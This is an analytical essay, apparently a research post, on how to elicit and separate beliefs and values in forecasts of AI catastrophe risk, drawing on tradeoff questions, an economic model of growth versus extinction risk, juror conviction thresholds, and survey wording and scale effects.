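Removing the payment may reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested a scoring rule that pays in chances of winning a prize. Participants knew the correct probabilities, but more than 40% of their reports were wrong when the researchers clearly explained the incentives. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a study in which Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared such methods with simple unpaid questions and found that the complex methods did not always produce better data.

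Participants in these experiments had little reason to mislead anyone, but people who forecast AI risk often have one. Karger and colleagues worry that forecasters might exaggerate climate risks to build support for a carbon tax, and they rely on later accuracy scores to discourage this. Someone who wants AI regulation can likewise say 30% while believing 10%, and an employee at an AI company who fears regulation can say 1%. If the question is about extinction by 2100, the advocate could get a worse score for exaggerating, but not until 2100. The employee would get a worse score for understating the risk only if extinction happened, and then nobody would be left to calculate it.

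## Asking forecasters what they would trade against AI risk

An interviewer can elicit values directly by asking how much of one good a person would give up for a stated change in another (a *tradeoff question*). The interviewer then converts the answer into the person's cost ratio, M/F, where M is the loss from ignoring a real danger and F is the loss from a needless precaution.

### Five ways to ask for the same ratio

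Ruth's cost ratio is 99 and Tomas's is 4. Suppose the precaution is a ten-year pause in developing more powerful AI, that the pause would certainly prevent a catastrophe, and that each of them considers a needless pause as bad as losing $10,000. The table shows how they would answer if they were consistent.

| Question | Ruth | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| What is the highest risk of catastrophe at which you would still go ahead without a pause? | 1% | 20% |
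| How long a delay would you accept to lower the risk by one percentage point? | 9.9 years | 5 months |
| A needless pause is certain in one case. In the other, a catastrophe happens with probability q, and otherwise you lose nothing. At what q are the two equally bad? | 1.01% | 25% |
| How much would you pay to lower the risk by one percentage point? | $9,900 | $400 |
| How many needless pauses would be as bad as one catastrophe? | 99 | 4 |

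The first answer is sometimes called the "Faust parameter". A commenter on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* credits the term to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. If the highest acceptable risk is r, the cost ratio is (1 − r)/r, which for Tomas is 80/20, or 4.

The third question is a *standard gamble*, in which a person compares a sure outcome with a lottery. The sure loss F equals q × M, so the cost ratio is 1/q. Tomas answers 25% here but 20% to the first question because the simple formula for the action threshold counts a justified pause as no loss, while in the gamble the pause is a certain loss. A real pause would take ten years even if it prevented a disaster, so 25% is probably the better guide to when he should support one. For Ruth the difference is negligible.

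The interviewer converts an answer about delay by multiplying it by 100, because a catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as a one-point risk of it. Ruth's answer of 9.9 years implies that a catastrophe is as bad as 990 years of delay, or 99 needless ten-year pauses. This assumes that every year of delay is equally bad. The interviewer can check by asking how long a delay Ruth would accept for a ten-point fall in risk, which should be 99 years. If she says 15, she isn't scaling her answer to the size of the benefit, and her ratio could be anywhere from 15 to 99, depending on which answer we use.

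An answer in dollars depends on how much money the person has. The economist Charles Jones uses a figure of about $10 million for the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which a typical 40-year-old American trades money against small risks of death. At that rate, a one-percentage-point fall in the risk of dying is worth $100,000, or two and a half years of average consumption. Ruth's answer of $9,900 is about a tenth of this. She may have no more to spend, or may assume that other people will pay too, so her answer doesn't show that she values humanity's survival less than one American life.

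The last question compares two outcomes directly, so it needs no probabilities, but hardly anyone can picture 99 needless pauses. An interviewer could use an intermediate outcome, asking how much worse extinction is than the death of 10% of humanity, and how much worse those deaths are than a needless pause. Multiplying the two answers gives the ratio, but it also multiplies their errors. If both of Ruth's answers were twice as high as they should be, her ratio would come out at about 400 instead of 99.

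### What else goes into the answers

Answers about delay depend heavily on how people value the distant future. Suppose two people agree that a pause would lower the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, and that surviving would lead to an endless good future which the pause would merely postpone. If they discount the future at a yearly rate ρ, the longest delay D they should accept satisfies

0.91 × e^(−ρD) = 0.90

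D is just over six months at a discount rate of 2% a year, and 11 years at 0.1%. Two people who used these rates could give answers that differ twentyfold while agreeing about how good that future would be in any given year.

Forecasters may also disagree about whose lives count. Suppose that 1% of the people now alive die each year, and that safe advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths. Delaying it by a year would then lead to as many deaths among people alive today as a one-percentage-point risk of extinction does on average. A forecaster who counts only these people should therefore accept about a year of delay for each percentage point of risk it removes. Counting future generations as well would justify a much longer delay.

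Both calculations depend on a forecast of how much good AI would do. A person who expects AI to cure most diseases will give a lower cost ratio for a pause than an equally cautious person who expects slightly better software. To compare their values, an interviewer therefore has to tell both of them which benefits to assume, as well as which danger.

### Ratios implied by an economic model

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed probability of killing everyone. If g is the growth rate, δ the yearly risk and T the number of years of use, the society chooses T to maximise

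e^(−δT) × u(c)

where the first term is the probability of survival and u(c) is the utility of the consumption level c that growth has reached by then. Being dead has a utility of zero.

The society should continue as long as a year of life is worth less than g/δ years of consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. For Americans, a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption, because it is valued at around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000 a year. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10, so the society should continue until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

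How soon this happens depends on risk aversion, which in the model measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. The second and third columns below are Jones's results. The last two follow from his utility functions and apply to a single choice between today's consumption and a gamble on the higher level.

| Risk aversion | Rise in consumption before stopping | Total extinction risk accepted | Cost ratio for a single gamble | Highest acceptable risk for a single gamble |
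|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 33% | 1.5 | 40% |
| 2 | 57% | 4% | 16.5 | 5.7% |
| 3 | 27% | 2% | 31.5 | 3.1% |

In the first row, life today has a utility of 6 and life after the 55-fold rise has a utility of 10. Going ahead when AI is deadly loses 6, and refusing when it is safe loses 4, so the ratio of these losses is 1.5 and the highest acceptable risk is 40%. The 33% is lower because a society that stops at the best moment has taken only the years of growth that were worth their risk. An analyst who treated the 33% as a Faust parameter would overestimate the ratio as 2.

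When risk aversion is 2, utility can't exceed 7. Even infinite consumption would add only 1 to today's 6, so the cost ratio can't fall below 6 and no increase in wealth justifies a risk of more than about 14%.

Beliefs matter as much as values in this model. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, and the society should never start using AI at any of the three levels of risk aversion. A forecaster with the lowest risk aversion could therefore go from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none, without any change in values. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

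How much AI risk a person should accept also depends on their income. Suppose two people have the same utility function, with a risk aversion of 2, but one consumes as much as the average American and the other consumes half as much. At a yearly risk of 2%, the first should refuse AI, but the second should want to use it for more than five years and accept a total risk of about 10%. We might mistake this difference for a moral disagreement.

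Population size and the discount rate cancel out of Jones's calculation, because the same people would either enjoy the growth or lose their lives, and both gains and losses last forever. They don't cancel in the question about delay, where people can have the benefits later. The commenter on LessWrong objects that Jones leaves out the real arguments against extinction and so "massively overvalues options that risk extinction". The objection is strongest if waiting would make AI safer, since refusing AI now would then postpone the benefits instead of giving them up.

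Jones finds an exception to his cautious results when AI also lowers death rates. A large extinction risk can then be worth taking even for people with a risk aversion of 2 or more, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. An interviewer who asks for a Faust parameter should therefore say whether the AI would extend people's lives.

### Jurors' thresholds for convicting

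Jurors face a similar decision about whether to act against a danger that may not be real, and researchers have studied their thresholds for decades. In 1968, the law professor John Kaplan showed that a juror's threshold depends on how bad it is to convict an innocent person compared with acquitting a guilty one. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, a juror should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

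Other jurists preferred different ratios. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019) mentions Matthew Hale's five to one, which implies a threshold of 83%, and John Fortescue's twenty to one, which implies 95%. Courts quote such ratios approvingly but have consistently refused to include them in jury instructions.

Researchers have measured jurors' thresholds mainly by asking how certain they must be to convict, or by asking how bad it is to convict an innocent person and to acquit a guilty one, then calculating the threshold. *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, by Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson, reports that some judges and mock jurors state a threshold of about 90% or higher, though others state much lower ones. The calculated thresholds are often far below 90%. In *On Informing Jurors of Potential Sanctions*, Teitcher (2017) cites a sample of undergraduates and a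 sample of people eligible for jury service who rated the two errors as about equally bad. In national surveys of more than 12,000 Americans, reported in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, a majority did the same.

| | How bad a false conviction is, compared with a false acquittal | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Blackstone | 10 times as bad | 91% |
| Juror who states a threshold of 90% | 9 times as bad | 90% |
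| Juror who rates the errors as equal | Equally bad | 50% |

The gap between the last two rows is 40 percentage points, or a ninefold difference in the ratio. Part of it could come from different studies questioning different people. But Dhami (2008), in *On measuring quantitative interpretations of reasonable doubt*, compared the methods within one experiment and found that they gave significantly different thresholds. The thresholds were also uncorrelated, so people who stated a high threshold were no more likely than others to have a high calculated one.

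Dhami's third method was to ask people how well each of a range of probabilities fitted the phrase "reasonable doubt". This can show that one person accepts a wide range, which a researcher who asked for a single number would miss. Dhami and colleagues report that one person's range may run from around 50% to over 90%. For such a person, a false conviction is anywhere from about as bad as a false acquittal to more than nine times as bad.

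All three methods predicted verdicts equally well, so we can't use the verdicts to decide which threshold is the real one. In a second experiment, judicial instructions changed the thresholds people stated but had no significant effect on the other two measures. People who say 90% may partly be repeating what they think the law requires. A forecaster of AI risk could likewise say that no risk above 1% is acceptable because it sounds responsible, then say that one error is 10 times as bad as the other when asked to compare them. An interviewer who asked only one of these questions wouldn't notice the conflict.

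How people rate the errors seems to affect their decisions. *Error Aversions and Due Process* describes a study in which everyone saw the same evidence. Among people who most wanted to avoid false acquittals, 58% convicted, compared with 25% of those who most wanted to avoid false convictions.

Kaplan's formula assumes that jurors first judge the evidence and then apply a threshold. But the same article reports that people who consider false acquittals at least as bad as false convictions are also more receptive to the prosecution's evidence, so jurors' values may affect their likelihood ratios as well as their thresholds. If this is also true of forecasters, someone who dreads missing a real danger will find a laboratory's worrying test result more convincing than someone who dreads a false alarm. Asking separately for the likelihood ratio and for how bad a missed danger is relative to a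 false alarm would then not fully separate beliefs from utilities.

### Thresholds that ignore the stakes

A third kind of threshold comes from jurors' verdicts. Teitcher asked mock jurors for a verdict and for the probability that the defendant was guilty, then fitted a curve showing how the share of guilty verdicts rises with that probability. The threshold is the probability at which a juror is equally likely to convict or acquit. Because the jurors stated this probability themselves, only the threshold has to be inferred from their verdicts.

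If jurors followed decision theory, they would demand more certainty when the punishment was harsher, because convicting an innocent person would be worse. In Teitcher's first experiment, 102 people considered a charge of grand theft or manslaughter. They expected different punishments for the two crimes, but their thresholds for conviction did not differ. In the second, some of the 297 participants read what the sentence would be, such as 2 to 6 years or 7 to 20 years, and their thresholds again did not depend on it. Samples of this size could miss a small effect. A harsher sentence may also go with a more serious crime, which makes a false acquittal worse and could leave the ratio between the harms of the two errors unchanged.

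An interviewer could test forecasters of AI risk for the same insensitivity. If Ruth would support a ten-year pause only when the risk is at least 1%, she should need a risk of nearly 2% to support one that meant giving up twice as much. If she again says 1%, she may be using a fixed idea of what counts as a serious risk, without weighing the risk against what each precaution would sacrifice.

Questions about numbers of errors can also mislead. In a Texas case, a defence lawyer asked 61 prospective jurors whether they agreed with Blackstone's ratio, that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer, and 49 disagreed. The appeal court pointed out that the 49 might have thought ten was too many, too few, or that no error was acceptable. Someone who rejects the statement "better ten needless pauses than one catastrophe" could have any of these reasons.

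Blackstone's ratio of ten to one describes how jurors should weigh convicting an innocent person against acquitting a guilty one, but how often they make each error also depends on the cases they see. Suppose that 100 defendants each have a 95% chance of being guilty, and that jurors use Blackstone's threshold of 91%. They convict all 100, so on average five innocent people go to prison and no guilty person escapes. Similarly, if people had raised many false alarms about AI, we could infer little from that record about how they weigh false alarms against missed dangers.

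### Public surveys about priorities

Some surveys of opinion about AI ask how important the risk is. The survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covered priority as well as probability. Answers about priority depend on beliefs as well as values, so they don't give a cost ratio on their own. A person can give AI risk a high priority because they think a catastrophe is likely, because they think it would be exceptionally bad, or because they think governments could prevent it cheaply.

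Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered US voters. In it, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

If "likely" means a probability above 50%, and these voters thought the risk too small to justify a precaution, their cost ratio would have to be below 1, meaning that they considered a needless precaution worse than ignoring a real threat of extinction. Few people can believe that. They may have been thinking of extinction centuries from now, doubted that any politician could prevent it, or said "likely" without meaning a probability above 50%. The pollsters didn't ask what voters would give up to lower the risk, so the poll doesn't show that they "don't care".

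### Whether people who disagree about AI risk have different values

If everyone had the same cost ratio, researchers could explain disagreements about AI policy by studying beliefs alone. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for differences in values in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and compare optimists with pessimists. They then counted the *root* disagreements, those that would remain if the two speakers settled all the others.

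| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements about existential risk | Share expected from how often speakers used such premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The abstract of an earlier version of *Why They Disagree* stated that the debate did not involve "significant disagreements on moral values". The revised paper claims only that values come up less often as a source of disagreement than their share of the arguments would suggest. Koçak and colleagues compare Yann LeCun, who thinks people can manage the risks through gradual development, with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible in the long run. They conclude that both consider extinction unacceptable and disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover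 from its failures.

Speakers often leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues address this by inferring missing premises, which made up 42.5% of the value premises their method found. The premise that extinction is unacceptable is easy to infer, but nearly everyone shares it. Ruth and Tomas would both accept it and still disagree about a pause, because they differ on how much worse extinction is than ten lost years. If a podcast guest never discusses a specific precaution, the models have little from which to infer a cost ratio.

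Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about the danger, and arguments about how dangerous something is should be mostly about facts and forecasts. Values matter more once people argue about what to do. In a comparison of Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio on AI and jobs, which used the same method, two of the four root disagreements were about values, including whether the transition calls for urgent policy action. The number of disagreements also doesn't measure their importance, since a single difference in cost ratio can outweigh agreement about everything else.

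Koçak and colleagues also cite the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues as independent support, because hidden values could have emerged during months of direct discussion. Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement with the arguments, short-term expectations, long-term expectations and broader differences in worldview. All four concern what people believe and how they reason, and the study mainly measured probabilities. The study is good evidence that the groups' beliefs differed enormously, but much weaker evidence that their cost ratios were the same.

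*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, offers another explanation based on beliefs. It found that the experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were the least concerned about catastrophe. They might worry more if they learned more, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

The sceptics' comments in the 2023 study are more direct evidence about values. The participant who wanted the same policy at a 1% and a 25% chance of mass death called both "too damn high". Another sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". These participants' scepticism doesn't seem to come from caring less about catastrophe.

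Yet the comments don't show where participants' cost ratios fall within the most important range. At the sceptics' final median of 0.12%, acting is worthwhile only if the cost ratio is above about 830, while at the worried group's 20% a ratio above 4 is enough. If everyone had a ratio of 100, the typical worried participant should support the precaution and the typical sceptic should oppose it, purely because their beliefs differ. At a ratio of 1,000, both should support it. A sceptic who considers 1% too high could have either ratio. We also can't tell from "too high" what the person would give up, since someone might support safety testing at 1% but not a ten-year pause.

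To compare the groups' values, an interviewer could ask both to assume the same probability: "Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5%, and a ten-year pause would remove it. Would you support the pause?" By varying the 5%, the interviewer could find the probability at which each group switches, as Teitcher did with verdicts. If both groups switched at 1%, their disagreement about the pause would come from their beliefs. If the worried group switched at 1% and the sceptics at 20%, they would still disagree about the pause even if they all put the risk at 10%. The interviewer would also need to ask whether participants accepted the assumptions, because a sceptic who doubted that a pause would work could refuse it at any probability.

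## How wording and answer scales change each component

Everything so far has treated the number a forecaster states as the number they believe. The wording of the question and the scale for the answer can push the two apart, often damaging one component of a forecaster's view and sparing another. A simple model helps to predict which:

reported log odds = a + b × true log odds

"True" means what the forecaster believes, whether or not the belief is accurate. The constant *a* is a *shift*, which moves every answer up or down by the same amount. *Compression* occurs when *b* is below 1, which makes answers bunch together.

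A likelihood ratio comes from two answers, P(U | C) and P(U), and its logarithm is the difference between their log odds. The reported difference is

(a + b × log odds of U given C) − (a + b × log odds of U) = b × log likelihood ratio

The shift cancels, but the compression leaves the reported ratio equal to the true ratio raised to the power *b*. If *b* is 0.6, a true ratio of 10 is reported as about 4.

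Suppose Ruth gave her probability before and after seeing the evidence of deceptive models, and said how much risk she would accept without a precaution.

| | True | Shift that halves the odds | Compression with b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1% | 0.5% | 6.0% |
| Current credence | 10% | 5.3% | 21% |
| Likelihood ratio | 11 | 11 | 4.2 |
| Highest acceptable risk | 1% | 0.5% | 6.0% |
| Cost ratio | 99 | 198 | 15.8 |

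Both distortions make the cost ratio inaccurate, but Ruth's current credence stays above her threshold in every column. If the same *a* and *b* apply to both answers, they can't change which is higher. A researcher could therefore be wrong about Ruth's beliefs and values but still be right that she favours acting.

Compression can also pull answers towards a figure other than 50%. Someone who has often heard 10% quoted, for example, might drift towards that. Ruth would then report her current p(doom) of 10% correctly but give her prior as 2.6%. The likelihood ratio would again come out at 4.2, so it can be inaccurate even when the reported p(doom) is accurate.

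### Percentages and "1 in X"

The shift cancels only if both answers use the same scale. A survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament shows how much the scale can matter. FRI asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and their median answers, in percentages, fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* describes how the researchers then went back to the same pool of people, gave them eight or ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

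| Median answer | In percentages | As "1 in X", with examples | Fall in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | About 790,000-fold |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | About 610,000-fold |

In the model's terms, this looks like a huge shift with little compression. Both answers fell sharply, but the odds of extinction from any cause were 2.6 times the odds of extinction from AI in the first format and 2 times in the second. If answers about a crux changed the same way, the format would make the prior meaningless but leave the likelihood ratio roughly intact. Two medians are weak evidence for this, since the median respondent may have been a different person each time.

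Mixing the formats can badly distort the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone gives U a 2% chance when asked for a percentage, but in the "1 in X" format answers 1 in 30 million, rising to 1 in 3 million if C happens. The two "1 in X" answers give C a likelihood ratio of 10. A researcher who combined the 2% with the 1 in 3 million would get a ratio of about 1/61,000 and wrongly conclude that the person saw C as overwhelming evidence of safety.

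The follow-up both changed the answer format and added the examples, so we can't tell which change caused the fall. To find out, a researcher could show one group the rare examples as percentages, and ask another group for "1 in X" answers with only common events as examples.

Karger describes a further test in which the researchers removed the lowest examples. Several people then chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you have mentioned". If so, their answers depend on the list, and no values of *a* and *b* would recover a belief from them. People can use percentages just as loosely. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

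Forecasters who know the subject may be less suggestible. An employee commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament report thought so, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, and infers that further examples probably wouldn't radically lower their estimates. In 2024 Karger said that FRI had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. The effect is still a concern, because even one a thousand times smaller would turn the median expert's 3% into about 1 in 20,000.

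A researcher can test formats on rare events whose frequency is known. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she said 1 in 70,000. The correct answer is around 1 in 50,000. The example improved her estimate by raising it, so examples of rare events don't always lower answers. Karger also mentions an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov. After a few hundred people had taken part, some formats were producing more accurate answers than others. A reader who replied to FRI's plans, in *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, suggested asking forecasters to compare risks with one another and giving more weight to those who handle small probabilities well.

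These tests can estimate a person's *a* and *b*, but only for the kind of question used. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues point out in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that many important risks are unique and have no reference class. Learning to place bee stings between lightning and bicycle accidents teaches someone to use the scale. That should help them report a belief about AI, but not form one.

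Forecasts of exactly zero don't fit on the logarithmic scale. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, they made up between about 3% and 6% of the tournament's forecasts on extinction questions, and most came from superforecasters. Forecasters who answered zero probably meant that the risk was too small to be worth a number, not that no evidence could change their minds.

Careless zeros after the decimal point cause similar errors. Claire, the sceptic in the 2023 study, gave a probability of 0.0000001%, or 1 in a billion. If she would have been equally happy to write 1 in a million, the likelihood ratio of evidence that moved her to 1% could be either 10 million or 10,000. An interviewer could ask her whether an AI catastrophe is more or less likely than a particular newborn becoming US president, which has a probability of about 1 in 10 million.

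### Three ways of asking about extinction

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of three questions about extinction, partly to find out how much the wording mattered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the answers.

| What AI might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | People | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
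| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

Extinction caused by losing control of an AI system can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is one of several ways AI advances could cause extinction. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. In 2022 the medians were also 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

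The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a theory that would explain this, in which people judge the description of an event instead of the event itself. Spelling out how an event could happen, which they call *unpacking*, brings more reasons to mind and so makes the event seem more probable. In the survey, unpacking multiplied the median odds by about 2.1, which distorts the current credence. This distortion would cancel from a likelihood ratio if the forecaster had the same description in mind for both answers. But the wording of a crux can also unpack the event. A question about an AI system that evades shutdown describes a route to catastrophe, so P(U | C) may rise partly because the forecaster had not been thinking about that route when giving P(U). An interviewer could describe the main routes before asking for either number.

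The round that AI Impacts published in September 2026 again used three versions of the question. Portfolio reports a mean of 18.2% for all three combined and 18.3% for the general one. Wording may still affect the answers even though these means are close. In 2023 the other two versions averaged 16.9%, also close to the general version's 16.2%, because one was higher and the other lower.

Some changes of wording have no detectable effect. AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and for some respondents it added work on bias in AI models to the examples of such research. The 1,329 answers did not differ significantly between the versions.

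### The list of possible outcomes

Researchers in the 2023 survey also divided 100% among several long-run impacts, from extremely good to extremely bad, assuming that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" 9% on average. This figure should arguably have been higher than the 14–19% from the questions about extinction alone, because the category is at least as broad as extinction and respondents were assuming very advanced AI. The medians were closer, at 5% for this question and 5% or 10% for the others, so the difference came largely from people who gave high answers.

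One possible reason is that people start by giving every option on a list an equal share and then adjust too little. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen call this *partition dependence*. A question with two outcomes would pull answers towards 50%, and one with five would pull them towards 20%. With *b* at 0.6, a forecaster who believed 10% would report 21% when choosing between two outcomes and 13% when dividing 100% among five. Lengthening the list changes *a* but not *b*, so it changes the reported credence without further affecting the likelihood ratio.

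The answer scale may have affected the MIT study in which experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the 272 experts spread their probability for each risk over five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who knew nothing about a risk and split the probability evenly would have given catastrophe 20%. The experts did know something about the risks, and they saw one another's reasoning between rounds. But a researcher could easily check how much the scale affected the estimates by giving half of a panel only two levels, "catastrophic" and "less than catastrophic".

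The estimates for the 24 categories also don't determine the total risk. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If a single disaster would count under all 18 headings, the chance could be as low as 10%. Only a direct question about the total would show what the experts believe it is, and their answer might well be too low to be consistent with their estimates for the individual categories.

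### Dates and probabilities

The wording of timeline questions distorts a different number, the probability of a crux. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the probability that machines would outperform people at every task within periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years. It asked the other half how many years it would take for that probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Researchers who answered in probabilities put the 50% point 34 years away, and those who answered in years put it 17 years away. Earlier rounds found a difference in the same direction. AI Impacts doesn't know which version is more accurate, so it combines the two with equal weight.

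Question format can also change the likelihood ratios of the earlier forecaster at 10%. If C is an AI milestone that is equally likely to arrive in any year until it does, and a different format doubles the expected wait, as it did in the survey, P(C) falls from 20% to 10.6%. The likelihood ratio for C stays at 3.86, but the ratio for not-C rises from 0.47 to 0.74, so the same person would seem much less reassured if the milestone didn't arrive in time.

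*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) uses a design that could settle which kind of question works better. The 1,147 participants forecast various quantities, some by giving probabilities for stated values and some by giving values for stated probabilities. Each person later answered the same questions in the other format. Because the quantities come from past forecasting tournaments, the researchers can compare both sets of answers with what happened, which AI Impacts won't be able to do for decades.

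The gap is even larger between two questions that seem to mean nearly the same thing. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do all *tasks* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but reached 50% for all *occupations* only in 2116. Portfolio gives 2042 and 2098 for the later round. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases could have made their forecasts later. But only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the preliminary questions may explain only part of the gap. Swapping them between the two versions would show how much they explain.

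### Compression at small probabilities

With *b* at 0.6, a belief of 0.1% becomes a report of 1.6%, while a belief of 25% becomes 34%. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber argue that people compress their answers when they are unsure of their own reasoning, settling for something between the result of their calculation and a noncommittal default. If they are right, compression should be strong for questions about AI catastrophe, where hardly anyone trusts their calculation.

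Experiments don't all find compression. In *Misestimating Probability Distributions of Repeated Events*, Urminsky asked people about events such as the number of heads in ten coin flips. They overestimated the chance of extreme results however he asked, and so did experts, though experts were more accurate than novices. But Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2021), in *Individual Differences in the Perception of Probability*, note that in some studies people's judgments lean towards 0 or 1 instead, and that when people track a changing probability, their estimates appear to be right on average. A researcher therefore can't correct everyone's answers with the same value of *b*.

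Differences in *b* between groups could look like differences in belief. Suppose the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament privately agreed with the median superforecaster that the chance of extinction from AI was 0.38%. If superforecasters, who had practice using the scale, reported this exactly, and experts reported it with a *b* of 0.62, the experts would have said 3%, which was their actual median. The groups gave such different reasons for their forecasts that this can't be the whole explanation. Measuring how much of the eightfold gap in odds is a difference in reporting would require giving both groups questions about equally rare events with known answers.

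### Anchoring on one's own p(doom)

In the 2023 study of cruxes, participants already had a forecast for U when they considered what they would think if C happened. People often adjust too little from a number they have in mind, which psychologists call *anchoring*. If our forecaster started from 10% and moved only 60% of the way to 30% on the logarithmic scale, they would answer 20%. The likelihood ratio would then be 2.2 instead of 3.86, even though the 10% was accurate.

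Many of the cruxes in that study would leave at least half of the sceptics' forecasts unchanged, and anchoring may be part of the reason. A person who has defended 0.1% for weeks may find it easiest to write 0.1% again. To help test this, an interviewer could ask some people for P(U | C) and P(U | not-C) before mentioning P(U), and see whether their likelihood ratios are further from 1 than those of people asked for P(U) first. Changing the order may not be enough for people whose p(doom) is already well known, because they start the interview with that number in mind.

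### Gains and losses

Answers to tradeoff questions may depend on whether the question describes a gain or a loss. "Would you accept a ten-year pause to raise humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 91%?" describes the same choice as "Would you accept a ten-year pause to cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%?" Someone who feels losses more strongly than gains may be more willing to accept the pause in the second version. AI Impacts cites Tversky and Kahneman's work on framing as a reason to ask questions in several ways.

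A similar difference can arise with money. Ruth would pay $9,900 to lower the risk by one percentage point. If she were consistent and the sums were small compared with her wealth, she would also ask for about $9,900 to accept a one-point rise. If she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, she will ask for $19,800, and her cost ratio will come out at 198 instead of 99. The same weighting would raise Tomas's ratio from 4 to 8.

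Either way, Ruth's ratio is about 25 times Tomas's, so a researcher can compare people who answered the same version even without knowing which version is right. If Ruth answered about a rise in risk and Tomas about a fall, her ratio would appear about 50 times his. Asking each person both versions would reveal the difference, though people who remember their first answer may repeat it.

### When a different wording asks a different question

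The model assumes that a forecaster has one belief, which the wording distorts. But sometimes the wording leads people to report a belief about something else, as happens when one forecaster considers everything a crux would reveal and another considers only what it would cause.

FRI asked its expert panel to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress most closely matched a "rapid" scenario, and the average prediction was 23%. According to an update to *Introducing LEAP*, FRI first reported this as a plain probability and restored the original wording after readers objected. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would see no chance of a majority choosing it. Another might see a 23% chance that everyone would choose it and a 77% chance that nobody would. Both would predict a share of 23% on average, so no shift or compression could turn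 that number into the probability of rapid progress.

Asking people to predict an outcome can also mislead, so an interviewer who wants probabilities has to ask for them. Sun and LeBoeuf (2025), in *Prediction That Conflicts With Judgment*, found that people don't always predict the outcome they consider most likely, because they also consider whether it is likely in absolute terms. A forecaster who gave slow, moderate and rapid AI progress probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% might therefore answer "Which do you predict?" and "Which is most likely?" differently.

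## Checking one forecaster's answers against each other

A person's answers contain errors even with one wording and one answer scale. An interviewer can find some of these errors by asking more questions than are strictly needed.

### Six answers about one crux

Suppose a forecaster called Hanna answers six questions in one session.

| Question | Hanna's answer |
|---|---|
| How probable is U? | 10% |
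| How probable is C? | 25% |
| How probable is U if C happens? | 30% |
| How probable is U if C doesn't happen? | 8% |
| How probable is C if U is true? | 50% |
| How probable is C if U is false? | 20% |

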